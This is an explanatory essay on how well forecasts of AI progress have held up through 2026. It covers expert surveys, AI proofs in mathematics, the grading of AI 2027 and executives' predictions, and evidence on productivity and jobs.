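In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the LEAP organisers asked panellists to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The level superforecasters most often chose as most likely also rose, from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

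Murphy and colleagues list the Industrial Revolution as a technology of the millennium, so levels 9 and 10 roughly correspond to transformative AI. In 2025 the experts gave these levels a combined probability of 32%. In 2026 they gave them 35%, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. That is a small change after a year in which AI reached several benchmark scores years earlier than the panel had forecast. Panellists may be slow to revise their views, or they may think that benchmark scores are weak evidence of AI's effects on society. The averages alone don't show which.

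In spring 2026 the panellists also forecast when AGI would arrive. The definition was demanding and required a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it is conditional. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

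### The dispute over the scenario question

One of LEAP's most quoted results was misreported. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days and weeks, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's launch announcement. The announcement stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the organisers had asked panellists to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events.

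The blogger titotal, following up on a mistake that Yarrow Bouchard had noticed, explained why the difference matters. In titotal's example, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, but expects some panellists to misjudge what happened, should answer the question as asked with about 35%. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out, particularly since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and nobody can tell how many others did. The 23% is therefore not reliable as either a probability of rapid progress or a forecast of the panel's opinion.

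The Institute corrected the wording in its paper but defended the design, arguing that even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true, the organisers can count panellists' votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, added that its main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, not just this question. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking each person for their own probability as well as a forecast that the organisers can score.

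Bouchard also objects that even the slow scenario may assume too much progress, which rewording would not fix. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus expect a reliable household robot in mid-2032. If the slow scenario already includes advances that many experts doubt, panellists could not say that they expected less, and the description may have pulled their other answers towards faster progress.

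### Mathematics

As with the older list of milestones, forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054, roughly 12 years after the date for machines that do every task better than people. The two dates can be consistent, because a machine that surpassed every mathematician could still need years to solve such a problem, but they suggest that respondents thought a solution was exceptionally far off. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

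LEAP's experts will score better. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the 2026 proofs count, that forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The score doesn't depend on how early the event came, so it would have been the same if the first proof had arrived in 2039.

The AI companies have released several of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. If the code passes, it proves the statement at the top of the file. For the proof to count, people still have to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the original problem and that any written proof matches the code.

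The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, has the strongest verification. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of 17 million lines on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The certificate also describes a comparison of the formal statement with the real problem, so it is a better source on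 this point than the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, which stated four days later, on 25 November, that nobody outside the team had reported making that comparison.

A proof can be certified without anyone understanding it. Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December it had not decided whether to award the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

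The status of the Navier–Stokes problem is less clear. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof that it can, produced by an internal AI system, along with a version in Lean. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the two versions don't correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published another paper on the equations, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force acting on it. Late that month, part of the numerical evidence their proof depends on was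 still unpublished, and no outsider had reported checking it.

OpenAI also claims to have solved half of a third problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted in November that the company's model had proved the theory mathematically sound. They published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully. The other half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, remains open. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

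The forecasts would still have been wrong even if the Clay Institute never paid for any of this. In May 2026, months before these announcements, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) wrote that they would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". AI was also changing ordinary mathematical work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics papers on the preprint site arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial contribution.

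### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd names two mistakes in his own forecasts that probably affected other people's too. One was averaging an old trend with a new one. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends.

Suppose a measure has been doubling every year but may now be quadrupling every year. After two years it will have grown either fourfold or sixteenfold. A forecaster who thinks these equally likely and wants to minimise expected squared error should predict the average, tenfold. If the measure does keep quadrupling, this forecast will be much too low, although it was reasonable when it was made. Forecasts for other measures that depend on the same pace of progress will be too low at the same time. A long list of underestimates can therefore come from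 one wrong judgement about that pace, so it is weaker evidence of a general bias than its length suggests.

Todd also mistakenly treated benchmark scores as rising in a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A score cannot keep doubling past 100%, so it is better to track the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. If the odds grow at a steady rate, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly near the top.

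In forecasting FrontierMath scores, choosing the right curve helped little unless the forecaster also chose the right starting point. AI scores rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Adding the same number of points each month gives about 70% by September 2026, while multiplying the odds by the same factor each month gives about 91%, close to the actual 94%. But if the starting point is o3's 24%, also announced at the end of 2024, the two methods give only 53% and 55%.

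Assuming an S-shaped curve can also lead forecasters to overestimate progress. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly towards 90% because they thought the scores had reached the steep part of the curve. The scores stopped at about 81%, and Epoch could not say why.

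## Whose public predictions have held up: company heads, sceptics or scenario writers?

Forecasting panels answer dated questions written by others, but company heads, sceptics and scenario writers choose what to predict, and they often leave out a deadline, a measure or a probability. In Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicts that models will be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, but he gives no success rate. If he meant tasks that take a person eight hours, he was right at a 50% success rate. In February 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task it can complete half the time, at about 12 hours. At an 80% success rate, AI was still well short of eight hours in May.

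Marking predictions only as right or wrong also hides how far off the wrong ones were. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Taylor marks this false. But if OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations stands, McLau's date was about nine months too early, while the median forecast of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 28 years too late.

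Nobody has a full list of public predictions about AI, so nobody knows what share of them came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest ones. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, with four misses and one hit, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. All five were predictions that AI would achieve something, so the 20% success rate leaves out any mistakes by sceptics. Taylor finds that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but warns that people who expect AI to impress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

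Todd reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026 from different material. He compared forecasts, most of them numerical, with benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd has a stake in this result, because in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company heads' hype. He does acknowledge his own errors, judging that about three of his early figures for 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. The ranking is rough because the groups answered different questions, superforecasters in a numerical survey and company heads in interviews.

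### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post predicting how AI would develop over the next five years. In *Introducing AI 2027* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Alexander is a friendly judge because he helped to write Kokotajlo's next scenario, and a narrative without probabilities leaves the judge free to decide which sentences count as predictions.

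Five researchers at the AI Futures Project published the next scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In it, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025, AI takes over coding in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

The year 2027 is only partly the authors' prediction, though people often treat it that way. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, their medians for an AI that outperforms the best programmers were 2028 or later. Todd describes the scenario as a modal forecast, meaning that it shows the single most likely date. If someone gives an event a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the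 median is the end of 2029. The event is then more likely than not to come after the scenario's date.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario for each numerical prediction, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. The result depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%.

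Some of AI 2027's predictions were clearly too fast. AI 2027 predicted that AI would go from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, with OpenAI earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 against a predicted $18 billion. By Todd's account, that gap had widened by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year against the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company.

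How accurate the time-horizon forecast looks depends on which version is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

The AI Futures Project found that the hardest part of its scenario to grade was how much AI speeds up AI companies' software research. After the scenario came out, METR ran a controlled trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The project lowered its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start of the year. The scenario therefore got a poor grade on this measure, even though the project believes AI's help increased considerably during 2025. Replying to readers, one of the project's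 authors called the grade "arguably" too harsh.

The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. They had expected AI personal assistants to struggle to attract users in 2025 while coding agents began to transform programming. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees that consumers were slow to take up agents while coding advanced enormously. But the authors overestimated the leading company's advantage. They had predicted that it would be three to nine months ahead, and by their own estimate the leading American companies were within two months of one another.

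Readers disputed some of these grades. The authors rated the prediction that AI could help make biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. One reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stricter safeguards, which is a much weaker claim.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors used their grade to adjust the forecast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32, ending at the end of 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the scenario from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which shifted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

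Later in 2026 the authors raised the estimated pace to 70–90% and moved their dates slightly earlier. Part of the increase came from no longer grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench Verified, or the computing predictions for late 2025. They also said their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This assumption makes the forecasts harder to prove wrong, because a late arrival could be blamed on regulation.

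Naam thinks AI is much further behind the scenario than these grades suggest. Using data on real work inside OpenAI, he finds that the length of task AI could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in AI 2027. The authors' better grades are based on revenue and benchmarks, so both accounts could be accurate about what they measure. Naam's evidence covers only a few months, but it is more closely related to the scenario's central mechanism, in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers.

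Even if all of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026 came true, that would be only weak evidence for its dramatic ending, because someone can doubt the ending and still expect the early chapters to come true. Taylor's collection includes a 2025 prediction by Matthew Barnett that AI 2027 would look roughly correct until around 2029, but that American economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year to 2029.

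### Dario Amodei and the 90% prediction

Dario Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it might be writing practically all of it in a year (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

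Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the prediction a little over seven months later. Redwood, which works on AI safety, interpreted it generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and still judged it probably false. AI seemed to be writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into its shared codebase, and only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting throwaway scripts would have brought the share closer to 90%, but people don't usually count them.

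Redwood also estimated how much the result should count against Amodei as a forecaster. It took "three to six months" to mean a median of four and a half months and a 65% chance of success within six, which leaves a 35% chance of failure, the actual outcome. A rival who had given failure a 70% chance, twice Amodei's figure, would have earned one "bit" of credit over him, because log₂(0.70 ÷ 0.35) = 1. Redwood's author claims slightly more than one bit, which is a real but modest advantage from a single prediction.

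Redwood was more troubled by Amodei's response. In autumn 2025 he said his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether this meant 90% of all its code, he answered that it applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first statement. Redwood points out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that he had been right and that AI was advancing quickly.

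Other reviewers disagree about how wrong the prediction was. Taylor calls it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year later by a blogger who had expected to laugh at the prediction, concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly because his remarks were too facile.

The share of AI-written code kept rising after the deadline. Nolan's January 2026 *Fortune* article, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. All of these figures come from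 the company, and Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity more than quality. Still, a forecast of little change would have been much less accurate than Amodei's.

His prediction was much further off outside the leading companies. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

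### Does six months mean six to 18?

Todd writes that people would have "done pretty well" if they had assumed that events company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

Amodei's prediction roughly fits if it concerned only Anthropic. Redwood expected the company to reach 90% after nine to 15 months, and Anthropic's figure of more than 80% came after 14 months. For programming as a whole, his corrected deadline is September 2026. The figure in the *Science* study, published 10 months after he spoke, was 29%, far below his target.

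The rule works badly for Elon Musk's predictions about driverless cars. In 2019 Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Musk made his prediction long before the period Todd studied, so it doesn't refute Todd's claim, but it shows how badly the rule can fail for a technology that has to work safely on public roads.

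Musk's later predictions concern AI in general. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. Taylor rates it mostly false, though she adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 he said superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The deadline for that prediction is the end of 2026. AI has produced remarkable mathematics, but on METR's November tests it was still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

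In August 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalled expecting GPT-4, released in 2023, to disrupt software businesses very quickly. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He blamed economic inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and using the same tools. Altman was talking about how slowly society adapts, not about how well AI works, although Asianet Newsable presents his remarks as an admission that AI companies overestimated their industry's growth.

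Todd's correction therefore seems reasonable for what AI can do inside the companies that build it. Changes that depend on customers, roads or whole industries have been delayed much longer.

Several larger predictions will soon reach their deadlines. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be six to 12 months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours, which makes a clear success by January 2027 unlikely. Anthropic has also predicted that "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance of happening by early 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious in March 2025, when he said with 70% to 80% confidence that he expected such systems in two, three or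 maybe four years. That forecast does not expire until 2029.

### Gary Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known sceptic of the current approach to AI. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. He argued that making neural networks bigger would not by itself make them trustworthy, and that researchers should combine them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts.

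The essay set no deadline or measure, so both sides can say it supports them. Read as a prediction that AI's abilities would soon stop improving, it failed badly. Naam's figures for work inside Google and OpenAI suggest it has done much better as a warning that unreliability would persist. Marcus could also point out that the most convincing AI proofs are checked by Lean, a symbolic system. But a neural network found much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean only verified it.

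Marcus later made predictions that can be graded. In 2025 he said that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of that year. These are ten difficult challenges on which he has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Taylor marks the prediction correct, finding that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four of the ten. Marcus named a deadline, a number and a fixed list, which is more than Amodei or Musk did. His success counts against people who expected AGI in 2025, but it counts for little against AI 2027, which did not predict human-level AI that soon either.

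Marcus's clearest mistake was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Within that year AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months after Schmidt's deadline.

Schmidt was right about the quality of the results and close on the date, when almost every forecaster expected it to take much longer. But his wording was loose, because a world-class mathematician also chooses problems and approaches, and people still often do that for AI systems. He also expected world-class AI programmers within one or two years, a deadline that falls in mid-2027 at the latest.

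Other sceptics have made equally specific predictions that have yet to be resolved. Taylor G. Lunt predicts that AI will not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Lunt rejects AI 2027's prediction that, by July 2027, developers will need only a month to make a game of 2025 quality. Marcus predicts that household robots will be "all demo and very little product" in 2026.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra

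In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, and both deadlines have now passed. Hospitals use AI to help read scans, but American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record number of training places in 2025. That year Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

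He misjudged both the software and the job. Software can match specialists at finding one kind of abnormality and still be unable to handle every kind of scan. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. His advice would have been unjustified even if he had forecast test scores correctly.

Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest then was about five hours. Time horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent pace continued.

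On 5 March, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double January's figure. This was still below the 24 hours she had forecast, and the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. She now guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, though she doubted that METR, where she had started working, could build tasks long enough to measure it. In the spring, METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

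Cotra has erred in both directions. For 2025 she overestimated most benchmark scores but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached roughly $30 billion when she had expected about $17 billion. In August she reviewed ten other predictions she had made for 2026. AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics but roughly matched them in making videos and organising events.

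### The predictions side by side

In the table, "too early" means the person expected something sooner than it happened, and "too late" means they expected it later. The rows are well-known or precise examples, so counting them does not show how common each kind of error is.

| Person and year | Prediction | Due | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | The profession is still training record numbers | Too early |
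| Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | A small service began in 2025 | Too early, by years |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 | Too late |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false | Too early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About half of merged code at Anthropic that autumn, over 80% in May 2026 | Too early |
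| AI 2027 authors, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| AI 2027 authors, April 2025 | Leading company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system solves more than four Marcus–Brundage tasks | End of 2025 | Correct | None |
| Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians | July 2026 | Major results from May 2026 | Little or none |
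| Marcus, 2025 | Schmidt's forecast is "pure fantasy" | July 2026, by Schmidt's deadline | Wrong about the results | Too sceptical |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon is 24 hours | End of 2026 | About 12 hours by February, at least 16 by spring | Too low, in her own view |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open, with success unlikely | Probably too early |

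## Have the effects on work and the economy been overestimated?

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the economy. In November 2026 Hanania distinguished the prediction that AI would get much better very quickly from the prediction that it would transform the world. He grants that people who made the first were clearly right, but on the second he asks, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because AI has improved so rapidly.

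His argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require doubting benchmarks or mathematical proofs. Its strength depends on whether the effects are really missing and whether they should have appeared by now.

### Output and productivity

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour of labour should be growing faster than before. It is in the United States, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth also hasn't picked up as more firms have started using AI. Revised figures in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish financial newspaper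 Parkiet, put productivity growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. It was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Quarterly headlines often make productivity growth look more dramatic. The 3.6% in The Tribune's title is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) attributed the 4.9% growth in the same quarter a year earlier to a likely boost from AI spending, but growth over the full year was only 1.9%. BLS also revises the figures after publication. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, and three months later the bureau raised it to 2.1%.

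AI can add to output before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as output. Data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). This helped factories and construction firms add 196,000 jobs between January and October. The jobs created by this spending would exist for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

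The best sign that AI has raised productivity is where the growth occurred. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* described in October 2025 a Goldman Sachs analysis that found the faster growth concentrated in technology and related fields, such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. These fields have some of the best uses for AI, but they had also invested heavily in cloud computing and other software for years, and Goldman thought it premature to credit AI with all of the faster growth.

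### Jobs

Total employment shows no sign of mass displacement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but well below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. The slowdown since 2024 is poor evidence of automation, because with lower immigration and older workers retiring, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

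If AI were replacing many workers, unemployment should have risen fastest in "exposed" occupations, those with many tasks that AI can do. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 evidence review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), finds that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth.

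Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records from the company ADP to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. In June 2026, employment in the highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11% in the exposed group and grown by about 10% in the other (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81), so the gap does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not to assist with them.

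Critics blamed interest rates, earlier over-hiring by technology companies and remote work (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before AI was in wide use, and their estimates are larger than those from national surveys. SIEPR adds that, with further controls, the decline among entry-level workers becomes notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one, since the models of 2022 could replace few people. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a similar fall among workers aged 22 to 24 in government records, but Klement notes in *Graduating in the age of AI* that some of those trends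 also started with the pandemic.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu used the government's household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

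Both results can be correct. A graduate who takes a shop job because she cannot find work as a programmer widens the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, but is not unemployed. And if AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, Fairlie and Wu's comparison with earlier summers would understate its effect. The evidence fits a modest loss of good first jobs in some occupations much better than a general collapse.

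### How much firms use AI, and what they gain

Estimates of how widely businesses use AI depend heavily on whom researchers ask. According to SIEPR, the Census Bureau's figure is about 20% of American firms. More than half of the clients of Ramp, an expense-management company, pay for AI tools, but unusually many of those clients are technology firms. In a national household survey, over 40% of employed people use AI at work. Part of the difference is that large firms are more likely to adopt AI, so the share of workers at firms with AI is higher than the share of firms with AI.

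The share of people who use AI can be much larger than the share of work they do with it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Because that share is so small, the study estimates a gain in labour productivity of only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, even assuming that AI makes those hours 25% more productive.

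Few firms report large effects. In the Census data, only 5% say AI has changed their number of employees, and as many report increases as decreases. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet altered headcount or improved productivity. A large Danish study found that workers with AI rearranged their tasks and time, but their employment, hours and earnings have not changed so far. Evidence on profits is thinner. A widely quoted report from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that 95% of organisations got no return from their AI projects, but it dates from 2025 and, as Mint notes, covered only 52 organisations. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but this doesn't show that their customers profit from AI, since they may be paying for experiments.

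### Does AI save time? The METR trial

In most experiments, AI helps people work faster. SIEPR's review includes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices, and a trial in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. The results are worse when people have to judge which advice to follow. In Kenya, less-skilled entrepreneurs with an AI assistant earned lower revenue and profits than similar entrepreneurs without one, because they acted on generic advice that didn't suit their businesses.

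METR's randomised trial of experienced programmers, which ran from February to June 2025, gave the most surprising result. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). They listed 246 real tasks from their projects and expected most of the tasks to take an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long they took.

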